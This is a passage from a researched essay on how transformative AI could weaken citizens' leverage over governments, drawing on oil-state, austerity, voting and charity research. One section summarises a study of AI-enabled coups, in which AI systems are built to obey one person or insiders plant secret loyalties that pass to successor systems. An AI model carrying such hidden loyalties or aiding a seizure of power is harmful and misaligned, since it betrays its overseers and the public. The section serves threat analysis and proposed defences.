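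Governments may depend on soldiers and police for longer than on any other citizens. Kulveit and colleagues point out that a ruler cannot antagonise the security forces too much, or harm the part of the population they come from. This protects most people if the army recruits from every part of society, but few if the government can rely on a small, well-paid force. Automated surveillance and weapons would make a small force enough.

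### What the statistics on oil show

Political scientists call a state funded mainly by something other than its citizens' work, such as oil, a rentier state. In 2001 the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more on oil exports were less democratic, even after allowing for income and religion. He found some support for each of three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people make fewer demands. They can also spend more on security forces. And their economies can grow without creating the educated, urban workforce that tends to press for democracy. All three explanations would also apply to a state funded by AI.

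Ross (2013) reviewed the research in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* and found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. Petroleum is also associated with the outbreak of violent conflict in low- and middle-income countries, under certain conditions.

Comparing countries can mislead, however. Saudi Arabia was an absolute monarchy before anyone found oil there, so comparing it with Denmark may make oil look responsible for a form of government that already existed. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, tried to avoid this problem by following each country over time, using data going back to 1800. If oil caused dictatorship, a country should have become less democratic as its income from resources grew. They found no such pattern, and in many of their tests resource wealth was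 associated with slightly more democracy.

Andersen and Ross (2012), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed the same data by period. They accept that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the years before the 1970s, but find that oil clearly hindered transitions to democracy from about 1980. They attribute the change to governments in developing countries taking control of their oil in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies kept most of the profits, so oil money could not end governments' dependence on taxpayers.

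If that is right, the danger depends on who collects the income from AI. The American and Chinese governments could tax or take over large AI companies and become less dependent on their people. A European country that bought its AI from abroad would be more like an oil producer of the 1950s. Its government would still need its citizens' taxes, but would have trouble paying for their benefits because the profits from AI would go abroad.

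The research also mainly concerns whether dictatorships become democracies. Oil did not end democracy in Norway, Britain, Canada or the Netherlands. Venezuela is an exception, since its democracy broke down after four decades of competitive elections and reliance on oil money. Most of the world's people live outside liberal democracies, so the finding that oil helps rulers stay in power is already relevant to them.

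### Four countries that live partly on resources

| Country | Politics when the money arrived | Outcome for citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (oil) | Stable democracy | Universal benefits and a national fund worth over $300,000 per person |
| Botswana (diamonds) | New democracy with regular elections | Free or cheap schools and clinics, a pension for older people, high inequality |
| Oman (oil) | Monarchy facing an armed rebellion | Child deaths down from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 |
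| Equatorial Guinea (oil) | Dictatorship | Infant deaths down from 263 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 109 in 2010; most people very poor |

Drago and Laine treat Norway, an often-cited example, as proof that good government alone can break the resource curse. When companies struck oil there in the late 1960s, Norway had been a stable democracy since 1905, with little corruption and an active press. They also cite a study in which most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, while those that were already fairly democratic did not. This evidence suggests that rich democracies will enter the AI transition with the right institutions.

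Norway has always needed its people. About 70 per cent of its state revenue comes from sources other than oil, and most adults have jobs and pay income tax. Its experience shows that a democracy can share out an oil windfall fairly while its citizens still work, but nobody knows how Norway would have behaved if it had stopped needing them.

Botswana is a harder test, because it was one of the world's poorest countries at independence in 1966, a year before prospectors found its first big diamond deposit. Diamond mines employ few people for the money they make. The government took a half share in the main mining company, spent much of the income on roads, schools and clinics, and since 1996 has paid older citizens a pension whether or not they ever had a job. One party won every election until 2024, when voters removed it during a slump in diamond sales and it handed over power peacefully.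 The state had supported people whose work it hardly needed, and they could still vote the government out. However, about a quarter of the workforce is unemployed, and the gap between rich and poor is among the widest in the world.

The Gulf monarchies are not democracies, but they pay their citizens generous benefits. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, try to explain why some oil-rich rulers do this and others do not. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each received just over $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had one ruler for decades. Oman's sultan built schools and hospitals across the country, while Equatorial Guinea's president shared the money among a small circle.

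Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil-rich states support their citizens when they fear being overthrown. Oman faced an organised movement that wanted to overthrow the monarchy, and its rulers used welfare to win people over. To test the idea worldwide, Eibl and Hertog used similar countries to estimate how countries facing such movements would have developed without them. In the 15 years after a threat began, oil-rich countries reduced inequality in health care and education, and secondary school enrolment was 15 percentage points higher than in oil-rich countries that faced no threat. The results for primary schools were mixed. Separatist movements, which want to leave the state rather than run it, had no such effect. Neither did threats in countries without oil, which lacked the money to expand welfare.

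The Gulf states also show that governments don't always give the most to the people whose work the economy needs. About nine in ten residents of Qatar are foreigners, who do most of the work in private firms and receive little from the state. Citizens get secure government jobs, free health care and subsidies because they belong to the political community and could turn against the ruling family.

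Citizens of oil-funded autocracies lack a way to defend their benefits. When oil prices fell in 2020, Saudi Arabia tripled its value-added tax to 15 per cent and suspended a cost-of-living allowance for state employees, and no voter could punish anyone for it. *Refinancing the Rentier State* (2021) made Qataris choose between competing subsidies and kinds of state spending and found a clear order of priorities. A ruler who has to cut something can use such findings to choose the cut least dangerous to the regime.

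### Where AI differs from oil

Drago and Laine think the intelligence curse would be stronger than the oil version. Oil runs out, so Saudi Arabia has a long-term reason to educate its people and build other industries, but AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs human soldiers and officials. They expect an AI-equipped government to spot nearly every plot against it, and cheap autonomous drones to defeat an armed uprising. If fear made Oman generous, a government with nothing to fear would behave like Equatorial Guinea's. They add that rulers who hand out welfare to calm a revolt can always take it back.

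Eibl and Hertog are more optimistic that welfare systems will last once they exist, because a cut gives opponents something to unite around. But this only protects welfare if opponents can resist, so the disagreement again depends on how far surveillance and drones would prevent that.

AI could also cause a weaker resource curse than oil does. An oil state is independent of its taxpayers because it controls something scarce that the world will pay for. Bruenig (2026), in *Labor-saving technologies 🤝 the welfare state*, doubts that AI will be scarce. One online service lets customers switch between about 650 language models, many of which anyone with a powerful enough computer can run. If competition kept prices close to costs, the gains would reach customers as lower prices. A government would then have no large monopoly profits to live on, and it would still have to tax a broad population.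 This would protect people from a rentier state while worsening the revenue problem, as in RAND's scenarios with competitive AI.

The share of AI income a government distributes could matter as much as whether it distributes any. Cordella and Onder (2020), in *Sharing Oil Rents and Political Violence*, find that transferring a large share of oil wealth can prevent conflict, while transferring a small share can trigger it, and that direct payments to people prevent it best. A small AI dividend might therefore increase the risk of conflict.

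### The reply that welfare states already do this

Bruenig, who writes about welfare policy, thinks the discussion is more exotic than it needs to be. People in the United States already move from employment to joblessness more than 60 million times a year. Children, pensioners, carers and many disabled people have no job, and the editor notes in the introduction to the essay that together they make up most of the American population. Rich countries know how to support them by taxing income to pay for child allowances, health care, education and unemployment benefits that do not depend on having a particular job. Bruenig argues that labour-saving machines make this easier to afford.

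Voters and politicians worry that high taxes and generous benefits discourage work and so shrink the economy that pays for them. *We may miss the sweatshops*, published in The Argument, argues that automation should ease this worry, since the economy would depend less on people's willingness to work.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks governments would not know what to do, but a weaker one to Drago and Laine, who doubt that governments would have a motive to help. Most people without jobs today have a claim on someone who works. Parents support children and expect the state to help, and workers vote for pensions they hope to draw. The editor of Bruenig's essay concedes that whether the country will use these tools "is another matter entirely". Voters may not ask for them. In the poll Bruenig discusses, 54 per cent of Americans wanted the government to respond to AI unemployment by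 creating well-paid jobs, and only 17 per cent preferred direct income support.

Voters in a democracy would have more reason to demand support as their wages fell. Suppose the average income is 100, and the government taxes all income at 30 per cent and pays everyone an equal 30. A voter who earns 75 pays 22.5 in tax and gains 7.5 overall. If AI moves most income to the owners of capital, and the same voter earns 10 while the average stays at 100, the voter pays 3 and gains 27. The economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard argued in 1981 that the further the typical voter's income falls below the average, the more redistribution a majority should want.

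Real democracies follow the theory only loosely. Sweden and Denmark, where wages are fairly equal, redistribute more than the United States, where wages are less equal. Rich people can fund campaigns and lobby, and many voters oppose higher taxes on principle or expect to be rich one day. No country has ever had a population without wages, so the theory is untested under those conditions.

### Whether taxpayers are the ones with influence

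All three versions assume that people gain a say in government by paying for it. This link may not be crucial, even if the rest of the argument is right. In 2012 the presidential candidate Mitt Romney complained that 47 per cent of Americans paid no federal income tax. Those people could still vote, and so could the pensioners who receive most of the federal spending that Smetters could assign to an age group. If influence came from paying tax, neither group should do as well as it does.

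Citizens' influence may rest on something more basic than the taxes they pay, because a country cannot function if enough of its people stop cooperating. In March 1920 soldiers and nationalists seized Berlin and declared a new government. The elected government fled and called for a general strike, civil servants refused to carry out the new rulers' orders, and the coup collapsed within days. Most of the strikers probably wanted to defend the republic, and they could do so because Berlin needed them for its trains, water and electricity.

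Doubting the tax link therefore narrows the argument but does not eliminate it. A government could lose its tax revenue from wages and still have to respect voters, as long as elections were honest and the people who staffed the state refused to serve anyone who ignored the results. The risk would come from automating those people's jobs.

### What goodwill alone might provide

If support came to depend on goodwill, it would not necessarily stop. Rich countries' governments already help poor people abroad, who cannot vote for them, strike against them or overthrow them. In 2024 the main donor countries spent about a third of one per cent of their national income on foreign aid, whereas they typically spend around 20 per cent on social programmes at home. Some of the difference reflects stronger feelings towards fellow citizens, and some must reflect those citizens' power, but the comparison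 suggests that goodwill alone would pay for only a small fraction of a modern safety net.

A small fraction of a very large economy might be enough to support citizens. Germany's social budget is nearly a third of its GDP, but the same real support would take only about 3 per cent of an economy ten times larger. Even a fairly indifferent government might pay that to avoid trouble.

Kulveit and colleagues give a reason to doubt this calculation. AI systems and the companies that run them would use land, energy and raw materials, and could outbid people for them. Food, heating and housing might then become more expensive while nearly everything else became cheap, and a benefit worth 3 per cent of output might not cover them.

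Drago and Laine add a second reason, competition between states. In their example from ancient history, bronze was scarce, so only a small warrior elite could fight with it, and power became concentrated. Plentiful iron then let whole armies arm themselves, and power spread out again. On this view, military technology limits which societies survive, and a country that spent heavily on people it did not need could fall behind one that spent everything on data centres and weapons. This pressure would be real between close rivals, but weaker if supporting people took 3 per cent of output, since countries at peace have long spent about that much on defence without falling behind their neighbours.

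### Whether votes would keep their force

Voters in democracies now have leverage over their governments. Estimates cited in *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* suggest that a one-percentage-point rise in unemployment lowers the governing party's vote share by about one point, and a two-point loss would have reversed the 2024 American presidential election. Those estimates come from ordinary recessions, when the whole economy shrinks, so voters may respond differently to lay-offs during a boom. The essay predicts that they would be angrier, because they would feel shut out of other people's prosperity. It also notes that people react to job losses among friends and neighbours, so the political effect can reach well beyond the unemployed.

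Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, reports that American leaders increasingly propose an "AI dividend", some through a public investment fund. Sperling, a former White House economic adviser, would prefer full employment. Drago and Laine would sympathise, since they want AI to help people do their jobs rather than replace them. But a job protects a worker's bargaining position only if someone would miss the work, so a post the government created to keep people busy gives no more leverage than a dividend does.

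*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the gradual versions of the argument, points out that they also assume AI keeps advancing while people lose influence. People who still had jobs and votes could slow the process down. They would probably act on visible harms such as lay-offs, but Kulveit and colleagues worry about a version without visible harm, in which ministers rely on AI to draft laws, citizens need AI to understand them, and nobody feels worse off. Voters would keep all their formal rights, but using them would have less and less effect. A sudden loss of democratic government would be easier to notice and perhaps easier to resist.

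No country's people have yet become economically unnecessary, so the evidence cannot settle whether voters would keep their power if that happened. The oil research suggests that established democracies hold up better than new ones and that existing dictatorships would become harder to remove. The history of the franchise suggests that timing matters. The British reformers of 1832 and 1867 won rights while they could still cause unrest, and those rights remained after the unrest ended. Promises of a future AI dividend resemble the promises that the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's account had reason not to believe. A payment that millions of people already receive, under a law that a simple majority cannot repeal, would be much harder to withdraw.

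## How job losses, unrest or a seizure of power could break a government

A pension guaranteed by law depends on the government to honour it, and a government can fall within weeks. Transformative AI might bring one down if mass lay-offs, or the spending cuts that followed, led to riots or put extremists in power. A small group might also use AI to seize power while most people still had jobs. Safety nets can survive the fall of a government, however, and pensions have often outlasted the regimes that promised them.

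### What spending cuts do to public order

Ponticelli and Voth (2020), in *Austerity and anarchy*, counted the demonstrations, riots, general strikes, political assassinations and attempted revolutions that the New York Times reported in 24 European countries between 1919 and 2008. The average country had about 1.5 incidents a year. Small spending cuts made no difference, but the average rose to 2.7 in years when spending fell by more than 3 per cent of GDP, and to about 4 when it fell by 5 per cent or more. Tax rises had little effect.

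A recession could cause both spending cuts and unrest. To separate the effect of cuts, Ponticelli and Voth relied on governments' tendency to copy their neighbours' spending decisions. They measured how unrest changed when neighbouring countries had recently cut spending, assuming that a neighbour's past budget affects unrest in a country only through that country's own budget. They estimated that a cut of 2.5 per cent of GDP caused about 1.7 extra incidents a year per 10 million people. The simple correlation gave only 0.16, perhaps because governments avoid cuts when they expect trouble. The evidence that cuts cause unrest is therefore stronger than the evidence on how much unrest they cause.

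Most of the extra incidents were demonstrations, riots and strikes, and attempts to overthrow a government remained rare. The effect appeared only in full democracies, possibly because people elsewhere were afraid to protest or newspapers did not report the protests. Such protests can protect a safety net. In late 1995, French strikers forced their government to drop its changes to public-sector pensions. A year earlier, Italy's government gave up most of its planned pension cuts after huge demonstrations, but still fell when a coalition partner left.

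### How people vote after banking crises

*Going to Extremes* (Funke, Schularick and Trebesch, 2015) covers 827 elections and 103 systemic banking crises in 20 rich countries between 1870 and 2014. From 1919 onwards, far-right parties won about 6 per cent of the vote on average in the five years before a crisis and about 10 per cent in the five years after it. Allowing for growth and inflation reduces the rise to about 30 per cent of the parties' earlier share. Far-left parties did not make similar gains. Norway's right-wing Progress Party won 3.7 per cent of the vote in 1985 and 13 per cent in 1989, after a banking crisis in 1987.

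Governing also became harder as majorities shrank, more parties entered parliament, and the number of street protests more than doubled. Most of these effects had faded ten years after the crisis, according to the economists' summary, *The political aftermath of financial crises* (2015). Norway and most of the other countries remained democracies, so the usual result of a banking crisis is a weaker government that finds it harder to pass a rescue plan.

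### Whether automation would resemble these crises

Ordinary recessions had little or no political effect in this research. Even deep slumps without a banking crisis, in which income per person fell by nearly 6 per cent a year on average, had much smaller political effects than banking crises. Job losses alone therefore cannot explain the swing to the far right. Funke and colleagues suggest that voters excuse a downturn caused by an oil shock or a war, but blame bankers and politicians for a financial crash, especially when taxpayers pay for a rescue.

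If that explanation is right, AI lay-offs might provoke more anger than a recession of the same size, because employers would be choosing to replace people. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity* also predicts this greater anger. In an October survey of more than 7,300 adults, Americans already expected AI to make the economy grow without adding jobs (Berkowitz 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

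The political effects of banking crises may fade partly because jobs return, whereas people displaced by transformative AI might never get theirs back. A growing economy would at least give the government money to help them and make deep cuts less necessary, but any cuts could still lead to unrest. For a country of 10 million people that cuts spending by 5 per cent of GDP, Ponticelli and Voth's estimates predict 0.28 incidents a year if the economy is growing by 3 per cent and 0.38 if it is shrinking by 2 per cent. Their model adds the effects of cuts and growth together, so it cannot show whether cuts would make people angrier during a boom.

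Research on the political effects of automation is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) reviews studies of industrial robots and concludes that concentrated job losses can polarise politics when the help offered seems ineffective or unfair, but that robots do not inevitably lead to extremism. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) find that AI adoption raised the Democratic vote in the 2020 and 2024 US presidential elections because it improved local economies and attracted educated workers. The AI in that study was creating jobs, and voters might react quite differently to AI that removed them.

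### Public anger about AI

More Americans already view AI negatively than positively. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compares five surveys based on random samples, and all five found this. In the largest, a Pew Research Center survey from June 2026, 52 per cent were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 per cent were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the concerned outnumbered the excited by about two to one. Concern is common in both parties, at 56 per cent among Democrats and 49 per cent among Republicans.

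In a Quinnipiac poll in March, 70 per cent of Americans thought AI would reduce job opportunities, up 14 points from a year earlier (Birnbaum 2026, *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them*). But only 27 per cent of workers fear that technology could make their own job obsolete, up seven points in a year, according to Gallup (Saad 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*). Most of the concern is therefore about what AI might do to other people, and it could become much more intense if lay-offs spread.

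So far Americans have expressed their anger about AI mainly by voting. *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (Cameron) reports that in November voters sided against developers in 40 of 41 local ballot measures on data centres. It also cites Goldman Sachs economists, who see no wave of AI lay-offs yet and expect displacement to have a larger effect after 2027. *Why do we need social singularity?* argues that current protests are too small to stop the spread of AI but could grow if they merged with other grievances, such as surveillance or censorship.

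### Whether professionals would be harder to ignore

Bhaskar Chakravorti, a dean at Tufts University, argues in the Financial Times' *America's coming revolt is in the 'wired belt'* that office workers who lose their jobs to AI will be more powerful than the factory workers who lost theirs to imports. He says laid-off factory workers were "invisible" because they lacked professional networks and knew little about the media, whereas journalists, programmers and marketing analysts know how to write, organise and campaign. His research centre estimates that 9.3 million American jobs are at risk within five years, many of them in the suburbs of big cities. In *Forget the Rust Belt or the Sun Belt* (Angelo, 2026), he says just the threat of losing a job could be enough to make these people act.

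There are reasons to doubt that their influence would be so great. Chakravorti notes that seven swing states have a sixth of the vulnerable jobs, but those states also have nearly a fifth of the population, so the losses are not concentrated there. Brookings' *The political geography of AI exposure* finds that 62 of the 100 American counties most exposed to AI voted Democratic in 2024. Extra Democratic votes in safe places would change few results. Garekar (2026), in *AI job losses, the scramble for answers in America*, points out that AI lay-offs are scattered, while a factory closure hits a whole town at once, and that few white-collar workers belong to a union.

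The people with the most influence may also need the least help. *Measuring US workers' capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 70 per cent of the 37.1 million most exposed workers are in jobs whose holders could cope well with a move to other work. Another 6.1 million, mostly in clerical and administrative jobs, could not. An accounts clerk is more likely to be in this smaller group than among Chakravorti's campaigners. If professionals did organise, they might win longer unemployment benefits for everyone, or only retraining and wage insurance for people like themselves. Either way, they would have little reason to bring down the state.

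### When mass unemployment ends a democracy

Germany is often cited as a warning that mass unemployment can bring down a democracy. Unemployment there was just over 30 per cent in 1933, the year Hitler took power, as Dorrell notes in *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*. But it also reached about 25 per cent in the United States that year, and passed 25 per cent in Greece and Spain after the euro crisis. Dorrell reports that trust in political institutions fell in Greece and Spain, yet both countries and the United States kept holding free elections.

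Germany's democracy was only 14 years old, and many of its judges, army officers and civil servants had never accepted it. Its government had made deep cuts during the slump. By the summer of 1932, unemployed Germans could draw insurance benefits for only six weeks before facing a means test. Gregori Galofré-Vilà and colleagues compared German districts and cities and found that a typical difference in the severity of austerity was associated with a Nazi vote share two to five percentage points higher in the harder-hit places. Maintaining benefits in a crisis may therefore help protect the government as well as the claimants.

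Wealth also protects democracies. The political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi found in 1997 that no democracy had collapsed in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. Rich countries with transformative AI would be far above that level. But income may have protected democracy because it came with a large middle class that had something to lose, and AI could raise average income while shrinking that class.

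On this evidence, unemployment of about a quarter of the workforce would severely strain an established democracy but usually not end it. A young or distrusted democracy might fail at a lower level. People in all of these countries expected jobs to return, and nobody knows how long voters would tolerate mass unemployment they believed was permanent.

### Taking power with AI

A coup has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians to cooperate, and the Berlin coup of 1920 failed because too few did. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI able to do these people's work would let a small group take over a country without them.

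They describe several ways AI could help someone seize power. A head of state could replace officers and officials with AI systems built to obey one person. An insider at an AI company could build a secret loyalty into a system that the army or civil service later adopted, and that system could pass the loyalty on if it helped design its successors. The leaders of a company or government could also keep the strongest systems to themselves, which would give them more skilled planners, hackers and weapons designers than all their opponents combined.

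A seizure of power would require much less automation than a revolt by the unemployed. AI would have to replace thousands of soldiers, officials and engineers rather than millions of workers, so a coup could happen with unemployment still at 4 per cent.

Anyone plotting to seize power would face serious obstacles, though. Rival AI companies tend to catch up with a leading model within months, so any exclusive advantage might be brief. Controlling a country also takes physical force, and armies are slow to buy large numbers of drones and robots. Successful military coups are almost unknown in rich democracies. More often, an elected leader weakens the courts and the press from within, and AI that could do the work of reluctant officials would be especially useful to such a leader. The spread of powerful hacking tools would also make it easier for small groups to cause disruption at a critical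 moment.

Davidson and colleagues want companies to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, outsiders to inspect it for hidden loyalties, and several institutions to share access to the strongest systems. Sceptics point out that a leader who feared a rival's coup could use supervision of AI companies as an excuse to put allies in charge of them. Nobody has attempted a coup of this kind, so any estimate of its likelihood relies on judgement.

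### What happens to benefits when a government falls

| Case | What happened to the government | What happened to benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Belgium, 2010–11 | Parties took 541 days to form a government after an election | Paid as usual |
| Germany, from 1933 | A dictatorship replaced a democracy | Pensions and health insurance continued, but not for everyone |
| Russia, 1991–97 | The Soviet Union broke up and a new state took over | Pensions lost much of their value, then arrived months late |
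| Georgia, 1990s | A coup and civil war followed independence | The state pension was worth about $7 a month by 2000 |
| Somalia, 1991 | The state collapsed | State payments stopped |

Benefits that continue automatically are the safest. Belgium's caretaker ministers could keep paying pensions because existing law authorised the payments. During the American shutdown of 2025, Social Security payments went out on time because the law funds them without a yearly vote. SNAP, the food aid programme, needs a yearly vote, and many of the roughly 42 million people who relied on it received their November benefits late or only in part.

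Nazi Germany shows that a dictatorship can keep a welfare state and even enlarge it. It retained earlier governments' pension and health insurance schemes, introduced allowances for large families in 1936 and gave pensioners statutory health insurance in 1941. It also kept unemployment contributions high after most people had found work, and spent the surplus on other things, including rearmament. Most pensioners still received their payments, but Jews lost access to ordinary public welfare in 1938, the state later took the pensions of people it deported, and no court would defend the claims of those it persecuted.

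Russia's pension crisis came five years after the Soviet Union fell. The new state had taken over responsibility for pensions, but prices rose about 26-fold in 1992, and this inflation wiped out most people's savings. The pension fund relied on contributions from employers, and by the middle of the decade many firms were paying late, in goods or not at all. In 1996 millions of pensioners waited weeks or months for their money. The economists Robert Jensen and Kaspar Richter found that affected households lost about a quarter of their income, ate less and bought less medicine. Men who missed their pensions were also more likely to die in the following two years.

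Russia's pension arrears arose mainly because the government collected too little revenue, and an AI transition that destroyed wages could cause a similar shortfall without any coup or revolution. The government cleared most of the backlog in 1997, but it returned with the financial crisis of 1998. President Yeltsin had paid off many of the arrears shortly before the 1996 election, when he needed pensioners' votes. A ruler who had taken power with AI would not need to win an election, so would lack that incentive to pay pensions.

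## Whether charities could fill the gap

If a government cut benefits or stopped paying them, charities could help some of the people affected, but far fewer than the state supports now. American charities raise much less than the government spends on benefits, and many rely partly on government grants. The founders and staff of AI companies have promised very large gifts, but most of that money seems likely to go to medical research, poorer countries and AI safety rather than to laid-off workers in rich countries.

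### Where charities get their money

Charities get their income from donations, government funding and fees. Hospitals charge patients and their insurers, and universities charge tuition, but food banks charge nobody, so they depend almost entirely on donors and government.

Americans gave $617.2 billion to charity in 2025, about 2 per cent of GDP, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). Living individuals gave 64 per cent of it, and 19 per cent came from foundations, 10 per cent from bequests and 7 per cent from companies, according to Uchida's *Key takeaways from Giving USA on 2025 philanthropy trends* (2026). Religious organisations received the most, $151.6 billion. Human services, the category that includes food banks and homeless shelters, received $99.5 billion, or about 15 per cent. That is 0.3 per cent of GDP, compared with 13.7 per cent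 for federal benefits. Some congregations and health charities also help people in need, but a large part of American giving pays for worship, universities, museums and research.

Government grants to charities come to at least $240 billion a year, more than double what all foundations give, according to Urban Institute research reported in Axios' *Nonprofits say they are in a crisis* (2026). Such totals leave out government contracts and Medicare payments, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy points out, so charities depend on government for even more. In 2023, in every congressional district, the typical charity with a government grant could not have covered its expenses without government money.

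Koob and Tomasko (2025), in *Candid and Urban Institute*, estimate that if government grants disappeared and nothing else changed, the median charity with such a grant would go from a 9 per cent surplus to a 13 per cent deficit. About two-thirds of these charities would be in deficit, as would 71 per cent of those in human services. Few could run such deficits for long, so they would close programmes. Large European charities often depend on public money too. Caritas and Diakonie, the German churches' welfare organisations, run hospitals and care homes that are largely funded by social insurance and public budgets.

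### Why income would fall as need rose

Lay-offs bring more people to a charity and can reduce its income. States have to balance their budgets, so they cut grants in a downturn. Levey's *Nonprofits Felt Fed Funding Cuts Before The Shutdown* reports that more than a third of state revenue comes from the federal government. A federal shortfall would therefore also reach charities through the states.

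Suppose a shelter charity has an income of $10 million: $4 million in grants, $4 million in donations and $2 million from other sources. If grants and donations each fall by 10 per cent, it loses $800,000, nearly all of a typical surplus. If the number of people asking for help also rises by a quarter, it has about 26 per cent less to spend per person.

Donations depend less on ordinary wages than they used to. Two-thirds of American households gave to charity in 2000 and only about half do now, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review, and 3 per cent of donors provide 78 per cent of the money. If that split holds for the $394 billion that individuals gave in 2025, the other 97 per cent of donors gave about $87 billion. Lay-offs that halved their gifts would reduce total giving by about 7 per cent, and a rising stock market could offset that loss.

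But rich donors favour different causes. Jon Bergdoll, the lead analyst for Giving USA, writes in Fortune's *American giving hit $617 billion in 2025* (2026) that the categories wealthy people prefer have been gaining ground. After inflation, gifts to education grew by 8.9 per cent in 2025 and gifts to human services by 2.6 per cent. An AI boom could therefore raise total giving to a record in the same year that a local food bank lost many of its regular donors.

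Charitable giving also does not necessarily grow as fast as wealth. The wealth of America's ultra-rich grew from $11.3 trillion in 2020 to $17.1 trillion in 2023, but their giving stayed at about $85 billion a year, according to a commentary in Fortune (2025). Their annual giving therefore fell from about 0.75 to 0.5 per cent of their wealth.

### Giving in two earlier slumps

In the recession that followed the 2008 financial crisis, Americans gave less to charity just as unemployment doubled to 10 per cent. The Stanford researchers Rob Reich and Christopher Wimer estimated that total giving, after inflation, fell by about 7 per cent in 2008 and another 6 per cent in 2009. Food banks received more, but total giving did not pass its 2007 level in real terms until 2014. Meanwhile, government spending on unemployment benefits rose from about $35 billion in fiscal 2007 to about $160 billion in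 2010, an increase several times larger than the fall in donations. Charities would thus come under strain if AI caused job losses on the scale of a deep recession, long before it had replaced most workers.

The early 1930s are the closest the United States has come to relying on charity in a period of mass unemployment. When the Depression began, many places, including New York City and Philadelphia, gave no public aid to people living in their own homes, and elsewhere private charities usually provided what little relief there was, according to Piven and Cloward's *The unemployed workers' movement*. The federal government began large-scale relief only in 1933, with President Roosevelt's New Deal.

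In *Faith-Based Charity and Crowd Out During the Great Depression*, Gruber and Hungerman (2005) used state-level yearbook data from six large Protestant denominations, covering 1929 to 1939, to measure church activity before and after New Deal relief began. They estimated that American churches spent about $180 million a year on charity and missions from 1929 to 1932. New Deal relief averaged about $2 billion a year, more than ten times as much. The church figure includes foreign missions, so it overstates the help that reached unemployed Americans.

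Churches cut their charitable spending sharply in 1933, which could have been because the government had stepped in or because their members were poor. To separate these explanations, Gruber and Hungerman compared states whose representatives had served for different lengths of time on the House Appropriations Committee, which controlled the money. States with longer-serving representatives received more relief for reasons unrelated to local need. When the committee's chairman, a Texan, died suddenly in 1937, relief spending in Texas fell by 15 per cent the following year, compared with an average of 2.5 per cent in other states. Gruber and Hungerman found that each extra dollar of government relief reduced church charity by about 3 cents. The total reduction was about 30 per cent of the churches' charitable spending, but a tiny part of what the government had added.

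Some conservatives think people drew the wrong lesson from the Depression. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Whose Job Is It Anyway?* quotes the writer Richard Cornuelle, who said the belief that private institutions could not cope was a self-fulfilling prophecy because it led people to leave the work to government. Gruber and Hungerman's results support the idea that government relief drove out private help, and suggest that the loss was about $55 million to $60 million a year, or 3 per cent of what the New Deal spent.

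Church charity does not seem to have collapsed before 1933, as spending per member was fairly flat from 1929. However, The Christian Century describes private aid as having "collapsed altogether" by 1931, with churches clamouring for the federal government to step in. Growing need probably explains much of the difference between these accounts. The number of unemployed Americans rose from about 1.5 million in 1929 to nearly 13 million in 1933, so the same church budget provided about an eighth as much for each unemployed person.

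More recent evidence suggests a stronger response when government withdraws. Gruber and Hungerman cite Hungerman's study of the 1990s, which found that one denomination raised its spending by 20 to 38 cents for each dollar Congress cut from welfare for immigrants. That still left at least 62 cents of each dollar unreplaced, and the estimate covers only one denomination's response to a narrow cut in a growing economy.

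### The cuts of 2025

In 2025 the American government withdrew money from charities at home and abroad even though there was no recession, which makes the year a useful test of whether donors step in. About a third of nonprofits had their government funding disrupted in the first months of the year, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy (2025). Levey reports the Urban Institute's finding that 21 per cent of nonprofits lost some government funding, 27 per cent had it delayed or frozen, and 6 per cent were ordered to stop work, with some having more than one of these problems. Government had supplied 42 per cent of the revenue of the affected charities that provide services to people.

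Donors did not noticeably shift towards the charities that had lost money. Gifts to human services rose by about $5 billion before inflation, enough to cover a cut of roughly 2 per cent in government grants to nonprofits. After inflation, these gifts grew more slowly than giving as a whole. Total giving rose by about $33 billion, and most of the increase went to other causes.

Cuts to foreign aid were a harder test of whether charities could fill the gap. The United States spent about $63 billion on foreign aid in 2024, and early in 2025 the government cancelled more than four-fifths of the programmes run by USAID, its main aid agency. Giving USA estimates that donations to international causes rose by 4.1 per cent, or about $1.3 billion. Even if the cuts had removed only a quarter of the aid budget, the extra donations would have replaced about 8 per cent of the loss.

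These figures may miss some of donors' response to the cuts. Giving USA bases its first estimates largely on statistical models and economic indicators such as share prices and incomes, so a sudden rise in donations to clinics in Africa might not show up. It revises the estimates when final tax data arrive two or three years later. The White House disputes that all the lost money needed replacing. A spokesman told Axios that the cuts fell on "left-wing ideological pet projects" and on services for unaccompanied migrant children that secure borders had made unnecessary. He said charities could still raise money privately.

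Many charities tried to fill the gap and found themselves competing with one another for funding. Almost 60 per cent of nonprofit leaders in a 2026 survey said that foundation grants had become harder to get, and more than 40 per cent said their foundation funding had fallen, according to Candid, which collects data on charities. Foundations as a whole gave 3 per cent more after inflation in 2025, but more charities were asking for the money. Howe (2026) found in *Charlotte-area nonprofits face continued funding and operational pressures* that over a third of the nonprofits surveyed in Charlotte, North Carolina, in January were losing income from every kind of source, including individuals and companies.

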